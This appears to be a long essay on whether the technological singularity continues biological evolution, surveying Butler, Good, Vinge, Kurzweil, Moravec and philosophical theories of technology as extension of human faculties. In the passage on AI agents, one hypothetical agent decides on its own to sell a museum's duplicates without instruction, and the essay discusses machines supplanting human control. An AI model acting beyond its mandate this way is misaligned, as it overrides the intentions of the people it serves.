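# The singularity as an extension of biological evolution: technology and the passing of human capabilities to machines

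## The singularity, natural selection, and Samuel Butler's two views of machines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines exceed human intelligence and drive change faster than people can foresee or follow. Some writers see it as a continuation of biological evolution. In their account, tools first added to human strength and senses, machines then took over more human abilities with each generation, and this will continue until machines have every human skill. These writers disagree about what happens to people. Some think machines are a new line of life that will replace us, while others think machines are parts of us and humanity is still what evolves. Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent five years in New Zealand as a young man, published both positions in the same Christchurch newspaper a little over two years apart, attacking the earlier piece in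 the later one.

### Machines as successors, limbs and parasites

Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand in 1859, as Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius, he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than plants and animals had ever developed. He wanted someone to classify machines into genera and species, and he argued that usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes living things. He even found a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes it was broad and flat so that the hot bowl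 could stand on a table without marking it, but later pipes kept only a stub.

Butler concluded from this that humans would, over the ages, become the inferior race. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and this power would serve machines as intellect had served humans. He did not expect the new rulers to be cruel or ambitious. They would feel no envy, greed or regret, and would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, because they would still need humans to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Butler thought machines might one day be able to reproduce on their own, since people would be eager to give them the means, but he believed that day was far off. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. That impossibility would be weak evidence of servitude,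 because people could not give up wheat either, and wheat does not rule them.

On 29 July 1865 *The Press* printed Butler's *Lucubratio Ebria*, roughly "drunken night thoughts", which he presented as a dream after a late glass of whisky. He called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and expect their triumph, and blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now argued that machines are limbs. In his account, no lower animal had ever altered its own body by forethought until an ape picked up a stick. Long use of the stick accustomed the body to walking upright, and the stick then served as a weapon and a lever. The hand brought more objects within reach of the mind, and the mind grew with the body. Bees, poorly equipped with hands, never thought of adding limbs, and their civilisation scarcely changes. Humans change their physical powers every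 century because they keep adding limbs and organs, such as an umbrella, spectacles, a pocket-book that holds part of the memory, and a railway train that five hundred people can own at once as a shared foot.

Butler kept natural selection in this second version. He wrote that new limbs survived by it, became part of society and were passed down with modifications, so that a person is a child of the plough and the printing press as well as of two parents. On this account, human beings and their equipment descend together. Butler also ranked whole peoples by their tools, in the racial language of his day, but went on to claim that the main varieties of mankind were now the rich and the poor, since a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot. He partly withdrew this remark a few lines later, but it is still a good one, because if machines are limbs, who gains from them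 depends on who owns them.

*Erewhon* (1872), Butler's satirical novel about an imaginary country, contains three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". Taylor and Dorin describe the arguments he added there. To the objection that no machine bears young, he replied that flowers need bees to reproduce and ant colonies leave breeding to specialists, so machines built by other machines have a reproductive system of a kind. More darkly, he argued that machines live off their makers by preying on the human preference for material over spiritual interests, which leads people to put enormous labour into making machines "breed" better. Machinery also evens out differences in human strength, which weakens selection on the body, and Butler feared that the body might become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on the pipe. He had not considered in either newspaper piece that machines, as limbs,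 might weaken the body.

It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the successor theory "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun and had put it into *Erewhon* to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with a little ingenuity. A month later, in his preface to the second edition, he called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He thought better of the view of machines as limbs. In his preface to the revised edition of 1901, he recalled that it had led him to a later theory, which he still thought "quite sound". But he did not simply change his mind between 1863 and 1865. An enlarged version of the successor letter appeared in a London paper, the *Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865, four weeks before *The Press* ran his attack on it, and both views ended up in *Erewhon*. The successor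 argument could be sound even if Butler meant it as a joke.

### What "the singularity" means

Butler had no word for the moment when machines take the lead. The term "singularity" came from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that it appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and his sentence describes the speed of change without mentioning intelligent machines.

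In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could surpass people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Butler's Cellarius had called for war against machines, but Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument establishes that such a machine could improve on its makers' work, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each improvement were harder than the last, the process could stall.

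Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event and attached dates to it. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected the technical means within thirty years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.) Vinge listed four routes:

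- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the user of a computer counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence include people in what becomes superhuman, so his definition fits both of Butler's views, machines as our successors and machines as our limbs. For the route that relies on machines alone, Good had added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

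Vinge also made the comparison with evolution precise. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to take place in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, as "what if" questions, and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that ran the same simulations at far higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

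In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Humans and machines finish merging, and no distinction between them remains. He calls technological evolution "a continuation of biological evolution" and places both in a scheme of six epochs that runs from atoms to a universe full of intelligence. In his account, growth rates stay finite and only look like a rupture to people without enhancements. His view is close to Butler's view of 1865, which treated machines as extra human limbs, but Kurzweil expects the machine part to exceed the biological part. He predicts that by the end of this century, the machine part will outdo an unaided human mind by a factor of trillions of trillions.

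The working definition in the opening paragraph is closest to Vinge's. Unlike Ulam's sentence, it requires machines, and it leaves open whether people merge with them.

### What natural selection requires

Whether any of this continues *evolution* depends on what evolution is. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

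1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population will change as long as all three conditions hold, and these conditions do not require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0. At those rates, if both types started in equal numbers and had ample supplies, the variant would outnumber the original by about 40,000 to one within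 an hour. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so fitness depends on a variant's surroundings as well as on the variant itself.

Selection occurred in the tube even though nothing in it wanted to survive. Selection doesn't require competition for scarce resources either. Lewontin points out that it occurs between two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth if one divides faster. He also left the mechanism of inheritance open, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture.

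Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, including how to make things. It can meet Lewontin's conditions, but it differs from genetic evolution in ways that matter for machines. A skill that someone learns as an adult can pass to anyone who watches, whether or not they are related. Butler's clever monkey could pass on his use of a stick if another monkey mimicked him. Makers also borrow across lineages. A camera phone descends from both telephones and cameras, whereas a bat cannot acquire feathers from a bird. Bacteria do swap genes between distant lines, so this difference is one of degree. People also have foresight, so an engineer can reject a hundred designs on paper before building one, which is Vinge's point about "what if" questions.

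All this makes cultural change fast. It also makes it risky to infer what a machine is like from the success of its lineage. Many of an animal's traits exist because they helped its ancestors reproduce, whereas a watch has most of its traits because people wanted to tell the time.

### Three meanings of "extension of evolution"

People who call technology an extension of evolution may mean that machines literally undergo selection. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined a clear case around 1867, in a talk that Taylor and Dorin quote. His machine makes others like itself, the descendants vary slightly by accident, and those that best suit their environment get fuel most easily and stay active longest. This case meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Butler's watches are a harder case because they don't reproduce themselves. People copy the designs they like, much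 as farmers breed from the animals they like, and this also counts as selection if the copies vary and resemble their models. To show that real machines undergo selection, someone has to identify the population, say what the copies inherit, and measure which variants leave more copies. This is harder than naming the conditions. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists widely accepted selection among units other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence for it.

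Others who call the singularity an extension of evolution mean that machines continue a long trend towards greater complexity or intelligence. This is mostly what Kurzweil means, and Vinge's comparison of speeds also fits this view. Measurements over time are the evidence for such a trend, whatever its cause. The trend does not require selection among machines, since a company that designed every model from scratch could produce the same rising curve. Selection does not guarantee a trend either. Lewontin reports that in one strain of the mould *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) replace normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication, even though they are no better as mitochondria.

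Or the phrase may be only an analogy. The knob on the pipe looks like a vestigial organ, and the likeness may prompt a useful question about how designs change. But it cannot justify a prediction about machines based on living things, or the reverse. Butler's forecast of kindly machines fails for this reason, since the care people give useful animals is evidence about people and tells us very little about machines. Vinge admitted to the same limit when he said he had "only analogies" to offer about the weeks after the singularity.

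Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Rapid improvement in machine ability does not show that machines compete to leave copies, let alone that they have a drive to survive. Programs that evolve in a laboratory do not show that a singularity is near. A resemblance between a machine and an organism, however striking, does not show that machines compete to leave copies or that a singularity is near.

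The disagreement between Butler's two views therefore involves several questions that need different evidence. Do machines extend human abilities or replace them, and how much human skill have they already taken over? Could people and machines become a single evolving unit, as the merger view supposes? If machines became subject to selection, would it give them selfish drives, or would people keep selecting for useful ones? Does a machine need ambition, fear or any other human trait to be dangerous, given that Butler imagined machines without ambition inheriting the earth? And could people lose control of their own affairs even if no machine were hostile, because each new convenience is too useful to give up?

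## The view that technology extends human faculties

An extension theory of technology treats tools and machines as additions to the human organism. Butler's 1865 letter contained a half-joking version, and several philosophers have since defended the idea seriously. They disagree about whether technology extends the organs of the body, the senses, people's intentions, or the range of things people can do. If every machine extends somebody, then even a machine with all human skills would only make somebody more capable, and it would be a mistake to speak of machines replacing us. But a theory can reach that conclusion too easily, by using "extend" so loosely that nothing could count against it. In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, Philip Brey (2000) compared three of the best-known theories, looking for a sense of "extension" that is narrow enough to be meaningful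 and has no counterexamples.

### Organs, senses and intentions

Ernst Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877, reissued in 2015) argues that people unconsciously transfer the form, function and proportions of their bodies to the things they make, and notice the likeness only afterwards. Kapp, a German schoolteacher who had lived in Texas after his liberal views forced him to emigrate in 1849, called this organ projection. A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand become a rake, an oar or a shovel. His main example was the American axe, a far better tool than the German one. He considered it a finished tool because its proportions faithfully reproduce those of the human arm.

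Kapp thought projection was also how people come to understand themselves. Once a tool exists, it serves as a model for explaining the organ it came from. He regarded telegraph cables as the nerves of humanity, and nerves as the cables of the body. In a passage translated in *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), he takes up a remark from a Berlin discussion of the early 1860s that humans create themselves because art and science replace animal instinct in them. He did not count deliberate copies of the body as projection. He dismissed the iron hand of the knight Götz von Berlichingen as a mechanical frame, and he thought dancing and chattering automata were sterile imitations. But his claim that projection is unconscious makes the theory rather too hard to refute. If a toolmaker denied having copied an arm, Kapp could always answer that the toolmaker had done so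 without knowing it.

In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan kept the idea that artifacts do the work of organs, but not Kapp's claim that they must also look like organs. He held that every technology extends the body or the nervous system to increase power and speed. For example, clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the feet, and the telephone extends the ear. He thought electric media had gone further and put the central nervous system itself outside the body. He expected one more stage, "the technological simulation of consciousness", in which the creative process of knowing would extend to all of society. He left open whether this would be a good thing.

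McLuhan thought that each extension also cuts something off, which he called self-amputation. In his example of the wheel, writing and money sped up trade, the growing loads strained the feet, and people relieved the strain by moving the work of the feet into a separate device. The wheel then did this one job so intensely that the nervous system could bear it only by going numb. Numbed people fail to recognise the device as part of themselves, just as Narcissus took his reflection for somebody else, and they end up serving it. McLuhan compared people to bees that fertilise the machine world and receive wealth in return, which is close to Butler's argument about flowers in *Erewhon*. The physiological basis for the numbing is weak. McLuhan took it from Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, medical researchers writing about disease, and he acknowledged that they had not set out to explain inventions.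 His observation that people adjust to their tools, as an executive does to a clock, does not depend on the physiology.

In *Hand's End* (1993), David Rothenberg argues that tools extend humanity and also change how people see and define nature. A review in *Technology and Culture* (1995) places him between technophiles, who trust technology to solve every problem, and deep ecologists, who blame it for destroying the natural world. According to Brey, Rothenberg thinks that technology primarily extends human intentions, and extends faculties only as a consequence. People put their intentions into what they make, and what they make can then change their wants and priorities. A hand tool lets people carry out an intention with almost no interference, whereas roads and buildings impose an order of their own.

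Rothenberg also argued that technology can extend only the faculties we understand mechanically, such as seeing or gripping, and not judgement, morality or what he called the sense of place. This limit is weaker than it looks, because people can build things that work before they understand why. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, notes that engineers got the jet engine running largely by tinkering, and that scientists needed many years to find some of the physical laws that explain it. Similarly, AI developers can build a machine that gives verdicts by training it on examples, without first having a theory of how people judge. This doesn't settle whether such a machine exercises judgement or only produces verdicts that resemble ours.

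### Brey's counterexamples and his extension thesis

Kapp believed that a tool can do an organ's work only if it has the organ's shape. Brey offers fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as counterexamples. Because everything resembles everything else in some respect, a likeness between a net and webbed fingers is weak support for Kapp's view, and it is hard to believe that fingers inspired the net.

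McLuhan's theory fits most of these examples, since a telephone can do the work of an ear without looking like one. Brey argues that it fails because some artifacts do things that no human organ does. People do not give off even a modest amount of light, so electric light cannot amplify a faculty for doing so. Explosives and electromagnets have no counterpart in the body either. The claim that an ioniser and a hand both "transform matter" is so abstract that it is almost empty. McLuhan discussed electric light at length, calling it "pure information" and pointing out that night baseball could not exist without it. This is a good argument that lighting changes what people do, but it does not identify an organ that lighting extends.

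Brey finds Rothenberg's theory ambiguous. If it means that every artifact matches a faculty, electric light refutes it as well. If it means that artifacts extend intentions, it is a theory about the will, and Brey has difficulty seeing how anyone could extend an intention. He proposes instead that technology extends the *means* by which people carry out their intentions. Everyone starts with a body and a mind, and his extension thesis is that all artifacts add to these natural means. If you want an apple that hangs ten feet up a tree you cannot climb, you can get it with a stick, a ladder or a chainsaw, and none of them has to resemble any part of you.

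This thesis covers electric light and much else. Brey also counts banknotes and wedding rings as means, although they work only because people agree on what they stand for. Natural objects, animals and other people can also extend a person. A landlord who cannot work out how much rice to plant may hire an expert, who extends his mental abilities, and then labourers, who extend his physical ones. Brey's largest example is what the historian Lewis Mumford called a megamachine, in which an absolute monarch commands a vast system of people as if they were parts of one machine, for instance to build a pyramid.

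Such breadth makes the thesis hard to refute but less informative about technology. Lawson (2010), in *Technology and the extension of human capabilities*, notes that people do not usually regard paintings, jewellery, toys or passports as technical objects, and asks what separates them from hammers and computers. The difference cannot be that hammers and computers have a function, because food has one too, or that they are means, because most actions are means to some further action. In a 2017 chapter with the same title, Lawson uses the idea of extension to help make the distinction. As Pieper explains the proposal, technological artifacts extend people through causal powers of their own. A petrol engine runs whether or not anyone agrees that it should, whereas a banknote buys things only because people accept it. Brey's thesis does not distinguish between the two, so it can be true of all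 technology without identifying what is special about it.

### From the telescope to the AI agent

Brey also sorts artifacts by how they relate to the body. A complementary extension adds a function that no human faculty has, as a lighter does. An amplifying extension shares its function with a faculty, and it can do so in different ways:

- Replacement: the artifact makes the faculty redundant for a purpose.
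- Supplementation: the artifact and the faculty work side by side, as clothes and skin both keep a person warm.
- Enhancement: the artifact works through the faculty and makes it more powerful, as a megaphone does with the voice.

A speech synthesiser produces speech without a human voice, so it does not enhance the voice. Even tools that work closely with the body do not always enhance it. A saw needs an arm to move it, but it doesn't amplify an existing ability, because bare arms cannot saw.

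A telescope is a clear case of enhancement. Light enters at the front lens instead of the eye, but the eye still has to do the seeing, and the telescope and eye form a unit that sees further than the eye alone.

A car replaces the legs as a means of transport. The driver's feet work the pedals but no longer carry her anywhere, while her eyes, hands and judgement are probably busier than they would be on a walk.

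The pocket calculator is harder to classify. Brey credits the calculation to the user and the device together, because the user has to know which operations to carry out and in what order. That seems right for someone working out a tax bill. But if the task is to multiply 37 by 482, the device does the multiplying and the user's mental arithmetic is redundant. The calculator therefore replaces a small skill within a larger task that still needs the user, and whether we call it a partner or a replacement depends on which task we mean.

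An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself. If a museum director asks one, in a single sentence, for an online catalogue of the collection, the agent reads the museum's records, designs the site, writes and tests the software, corrects the errors and publishes the result. By Brey's definition, the agent replaces the skills needed for the whole project. It also chooses the operations, which the user had to do with the calculator.

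This series has no sharp point at which a tool stops extending a person and starts working without her. Her share of the activity shrinks from seeing, to steering, to choosing operations, to stating a wish. One rough test is what happens if she walks away halfway through. Nobody sees anything through the telescope, the calculator does nothing more, and the car crashes, but the agent still finishes the catalogue.

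The extension thesis is still true of the agent in an obvious sense, since the director wanted a catalogue and now has one. Brey's hired expert is a similar case, as is an example he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A hotel keeper who wants the front door shut can close it herself, train her guests to do it, appoint a porter or install a door closer, and for her purposes it makes no difference whether a person or a device does the job. Brey also notes that people design many artifacts just to relieve themselves of tasks they can do perfectly well. But in this sense the agent extends the director only as a pyramid's architects extended the pharaoh, whose ability to have a pyramid built didn't mean he could design one. The thesis is about what people can get done, not whether they can do any of it themselves or will keep the skills they hand over, which is a matter for studies of deskilling.

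The thesis still has some content, because it requires a human intention that the artifact helps to carry out. The director's request leaves thousands of choices open, and if she would approve of the agent's choices, it is reasonable to regard them as means to her end. But if the agent decides that the museum should sell its duplicates, and sells them, the sale carries out no intention of hers. It might carry out someone else's, since an artifact can serve several people at once, as a seat belt protects both the driver and the insurer's finances. If the sale carries out no one's intention, the agent is not acting as a means for anyone.

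Brey could reply that this is merely a malfunction. An empty car rolling down a hill is also nobody's means at that moment, but it is still an artifact that people designed as a means of transport. This reply saves the thesis by making it a claim about what artifacts are for. But unlike the car, the agent chooses steps towards a result. To predict what it will do next, we would need to know what goal it is pursuing, and its designers' purpose might be a poor guide to that. So for an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, the thesis either fails or holds only as a claim about the agent's intended purpose, which gives us no information about its behaviour.

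### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further, arguing that some things outside the head are literally parts of a person's mind. One of their examples is the game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by ninety degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

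Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They limit this conclusion to sources of information like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can consult easily and trusts automatically. He also wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

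Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of their main critics, reply that something can have a constant causal connection with thinking without being part of it. By this standard, Otto's notebook is a tool, unlike Inga's memory, even if the two are used in the same way. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is defined only by the role a process plays or also by the kind of process it is, and Otto's case cannot settle that question.

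But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their conditions exclude much of what the museum director's agent does. She has never considered most of its decisions about the software, cannot readily call them to mind and might not understand them. She has a new means, in Brey's sense, without having a larger mind. Her connection with the agent is much looser than Otto's with his notebook. The agent's resemblance to a separate person would not by itself exclude it, because Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind may partly include another's. They suggest that a waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite dishes.

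### Evolution outside the body

The theories so far concern what an artifact does for its user. Others treat the whole history of artifacts as human evolution by other means. The mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka described organisms as having receptors, which take in information, and effectors, which act on the world. Humans have improved both with instruments and machines, far faster than natural selection could have changed their anatomy. In 1945 he called this process exosomatic evolution, meaning evolution outside the body. His argument concerns adaptation and its speed, and does not depend on selection among machines.

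The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan traced the order in which functions left the body. *Gesture and Program*, a chapter of his *Gesture and Speech*, starts with animals such as the crab, whose body includes the tool (its claw), the movement and the behaviour programme behind it. Early humans moved cutting and crushing from teeth and nails to stones, so the hand stopped being a tool and supplied the force instead. Later, devices took over part of the movement. The spear thrower, for example, known from around 13,000 BC, in effect gives the arm an extra elbow and forearm. Animals, wind and water then supplied some of the force, and steam completed the transfer of muscle power. Finally, automatic machines took over the memory of a sequence of operations, and electronic equipment took over the programming.

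Machines took over fine handwork late. Weavers of the most elaborate Peruvian textiles and oriental brocades pick up the threads one by one, and mechanical looms matched that skill only when punched cards arrived in the nineteenth century. Not every transfer of work to machines freed the worker. The steam engine had neither a brain nor a hand, so workers had to stoke it, feed it material and correct its action, and they could be described at least as accurately as extensions of the machine. Leroi-Gourhan judged that steam brought manual workers the harshest servitude they had ever known.

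Leroi-Gourhan thought this history had all the characteristics of biological evolution, because later stages add to earlier ones without eliminating them. People still file metal and coil wire to make an automatic machine, much as he believed the human brain preserves every stage acquired since the fish. Biologists no longer think that brains evolved by adding new layers to an unchanged fish brain. Accumulation alone also doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Leroi-Gourhan admitted that he could keep up the parallel with zoology only "by way of paradox".

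He observed, more usefully, that the human body changes on a geological time scale while tools change with every generation, so people have to alter their habits and how they organise themselves in groups. He also thought that humans have done well by not specialising. A person can be a tortoise under a roof, a crab with a pair of pliers and a horse on horseback, then leave these behind for something else. This versatility has been an advantage over other animals and single-purpose machines, but it would be a much smaller one over a machine that could change tasks just as easily.

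Brey distinguishes his thesis from evolutionary explanations such as that of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who treats artifacts as further means by which genes survive and replicate. In Brey's account, human intentions are in control, so one can accept that machines extend human means without accepting that selection produced the machines. Evidence that machines extend human means is therefore not evidence that the singularity would continue biological evolution.

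### Whose faculties technology extends

The phrase "human faculties" doesn't specify whose faculties are extended. Pieper objects that extension theories consider only one user and one artifact, and ignore the people elsewhere who make the artifact work. He contrasts them with theories of technology as a fetish, a term they take from Marx for a thing whose powers seem to be its own but depend on relations between people. Pieper uses this idea to criticize Lawson's distinction between engines and banknotes. He argues that an engine has causal powers of its own only over a short period, because it soon needs fuel and repairs that other people have to provide.

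One of Pieper's examples comes from the social critic Ivan Illich, who calculated a car's average speed by counting both the hours owners spend driving and the hours they work to pay for the car, its fuel, insurance and taxes. The result was less than 6 kilometres per hour, barely faster than walking. Pieper also gives the reply that somebody whose family lives 300 kilometres away can reach them in three hours. Both claims can be true, because Illich's figure includes all the time owners devote to the car, while the reply concerns a single trip that would otherwise take days. The car lets its owner do more, but it may not save any time overall.

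The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, on whom Pieper relies, argues more radically that machines save time and space in rich countries because those countries obtain labour, land, energy and materials cheaply from poor ones. If so, machines extend some people's abilities by reducing what others can do. Pieper applies the point to AI, citing its high energy demand and its reliance on poorly paid people who label data and monitor content. Studies of trade that find a net flow of labour and resources towards rich countries support the charge of inequality, but they do not establish Hornborg's further claim that modern technology could not exist on fairer terms. The geographer David Harvey, who also writes in the Marxist tradition, rejects that claim. He thinks technology does increase what people can do, but that capitalism puts this power to bad use.

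None of this refutes Brey. His monarch extends himself through people who obey like corpses, and Brey ends by asking how well a society's technologies represent the intentions of its different members. But Pieper's objection does show that machines can extend human faculties without extending everyone's. The museum director gains a catalogue and a means of making more. If she would otherwise have hired a programmer, the programmer loses the work and gains nothing from the agent's having extended her faculties.

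## The view that machines are the next stage of evolution

One view of technology treats evolution as a long process that builds better and better ways of handling information. In this view, people are one result of the process, and intelligent machines will carry it further whether or not they serve anyone. Theories of technology as an extension of human faculties, by contrast, always need a person whose faculties it extends. Butler sketched the evolutionary view in his 1863 letter, and its best-known modern defenders are the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025.

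None of the three sets out the argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution builds systems that store and process information. Genes came first, followed by nervous systems that can learn within a lifetime.
2. In humans, the fastest change no longer happens in genes. It happens in culture and technology, which people pass on outside their bodies.
3. Machines will become able to carry on culture and technology, including the design of better machines, without human bodies or genes.
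4. Machines that do this will continue the process that produced us, so they will be the next stage of evolution.

The claim about culture is the easiest to accept, since our tools have changed enormously in the last ten thousand years while our bodies have hardly changed. The claim about machines is a prediction, and the claim about evolution is true of the lineage that led to us but not obviously of evolution in general. The conclusion does not establish whether the next stage would be good, although several of its defenders write as if it did.

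### Moravec's genetic takeover

Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University when he published *Mind Children* (1988). He took the book's central mechanism, genetic takeover, from a theory about the origin of life. Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, had suggested that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A crystal grows and breaks, and each piece grows again. Cairns-Smith supposed that the pieces keep the flaws of the original. Some crystals would have grown faster with the help of organic molecules that stuck to them. Eventually those molecules would have begun to copy themselves, stopped needing the clay, and replaced it as the carrier of heredity.

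Moravec thought a second takeover had begun. People now rely on culture, a huge store of information held outside their genes in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of this work every year. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depend on human DNA.

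The evidence for the original takeover is poor. *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Tim Tyler's collection of comments on the theory, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who reject it because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies, whom Tyler also quotes, agrees that the evidence is thin but thinks the principle of takeover is sound. The change from RNA to DNA is a better precedent. Many biologists think that early life kept its genes in RNA and that DNA later took over the job. But RNA still works in every living cell, so a future in which people lose one role fits this precedent at least as well as a future in which they disappear.

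Moravec also estimated when machines would be powerful enough to match the human brain. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he started with the retina, which sends about a million signals to the brain, each about ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between these ratios, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would have this much power in about forty years, in the late 2020s. Good graphics cards already do more than ten trillion operations per second, so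 this forecast has held up well.

Moravec was less successful in predicting how machines would become intelligent. He expected robots to repeat the course of animal evolution, and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) predicted that they would have the brainpower of reptiles in the 2000s, mammals in the 2010s, primates in the 2020s and humans in the 2030s. He expected conventional AI programs to master reasoning in the meantime, but thought they would need a robot's model of the world to reason about. Instead, language models learned from text written by people, without going through the animal stages he described. This weakens the parallel with biological evolution, but not the prediction that machines will match humans.

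### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec describes a single handover to machines, whereas Kurzweil places it in a series of stages that starts soon after the Big Bang. *The Six Epochs* divides history by where information is stored. It is stored in atomic structures in the first epoch, DNA in the second, the neural patterns of brains in the third, and the designs of hardware and software in the fourth. In the fifth epoch, which begins with the singularity, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe for computation.

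Kurzweil argues that each epoch uses the methods of the last one to create the next. DNA produced brains, and brains produced technology. Each new method works faster than the one before. He notes that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computer capacity roughly doubles every year. He calls this built-in acceleration of evolution the law of accelerating returns.

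In 2005 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it ends with: ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten years at four times, and so on up to ten years at 1,024 times, which adds up to 20,460. (A rate that rises smoothly gives nearer 15,000.) Just over half of the 20,460 years come from the 2090s, so the estimate depends heavily on the doubling continuing to the end of the century. A year of progress is also hard to define. We can measure how much computing a dollar buys, but there is no similar unit for inventions in general.

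In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his old dates of 2029 for AI that matches human intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. He still expected tiny robots in the brain to connect it to external computers. His forecasts about biology have been less accurate than his forecasts about computing. At a conference in 2003, he predicted that within five to ten years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. The successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s came later and work largely by reducing appetite.

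### Merging with machines or giving way to them

Kurzweil's fifth epoch is a merger of people and machines, in which people become part of what is superhuman. Moravec mostly describes descendants who take over while biological humanity retires. He meant retirement almost literally, with taxes on robot companies funding pensions and the pension age falling gradually towards birth. People would keep the vote and write the law into the companies' software. The two outcomes are easy to confuse, but they would be very different for anyone alive at the time.

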